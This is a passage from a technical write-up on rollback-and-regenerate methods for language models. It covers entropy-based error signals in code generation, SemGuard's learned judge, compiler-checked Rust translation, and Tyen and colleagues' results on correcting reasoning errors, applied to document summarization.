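The last two signals require five extra passes through the model for every token. Predictive entropy averages the five probability distributions before computing entropy, while variation ratio measures how often the five passes disagree with their most common token. Both did worse on average than single-pass entropy. Computing the single-pass score took only about 4% of the running time on HumanEval, so there is little reason to run the extra passes.

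Entropy also varied with the type of error. It averaged 1.85 for syntax errors, which a compiler catches easily, but only 0.94 for undefined names and 0.70 for invalid values.

### From programs to prose

A failed test is strong evidence that a program is wrong, but a document summary rarely comes with a comparable check. In UT-ACA, Zhou and colleagues used a learned detector instead of tests, and the logit margin alone was much too weak a signal. Even a perfect choice of return point can't make up for a detector's false alarms and missed errors.

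Even tests miss some errors. With the full method, 96 HumanEval programs failed the hidden tests. If all of them had used the full 1,536-token budget, they alone would have raised the average above 890 tokens per problem. The actual average was 644, so many wrong programs must have stopped early, probably after passing the public tests.

Better scores on the check don't guarantee better results on anything else. In the Rust translations, DTV used the compiler as its only check, and more programs compiled. But only 8.3% passed every test of whether they behaved like the original, compared with 9.3% for restarts with error messages, and that difference could be due to chance. Similarly, rolling back a summary until a detector no longer flags it may not make the summary more faithful to the source.

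SemGuard is closer to what rollback in prose would involve, because it uses a trained judge instead of tests. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scores the program after each new line, and if the score is 0.5 or lower, the system deletes that line and tries again. On one benchmark, SemGuard's rate of semantic errors (programs that run but do the wrong thing) was about 20% lower than ROCODE's. This suggests that rollback can work without running the code. However, Wang and colleagues trained the judge on pairs of nearly identical programs, one correct and one incorrect, and ran the programs to verify them. Similar training data for long summaries would require reliable labels for where each summary first departs from its source.

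There is also some evidence from reasoning written in words. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its reasoning and had it continue from there. The table compares how many wrong answers this corrected with how many were corrected by going back to a random step.

| Task | Average steps | True location | Random location |
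|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Random rollback achieved roughly half the gain on the first three tasks but less than a third on the longest task, probably because a random guess is less likely to pick the right step in a longer text. If the pattern holds for documents, the choice of return point will matter more there than in short programs.

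Finding the mistake was the harder part. GPT-4, the best of five models at the time, identified the first error or correctly reported that there was none in only 53% of cases. Tyen and colleagues estimated that, for most tasks, a detector would need to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for the gains to exceed the losses.

The value of rollback also depends on how often the model is already right. In the shuffled-objects task, rollback to the true location made 6.7% of the right answers wrong, though that was only three of 45. If rollback corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the rates seen in this task, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%.
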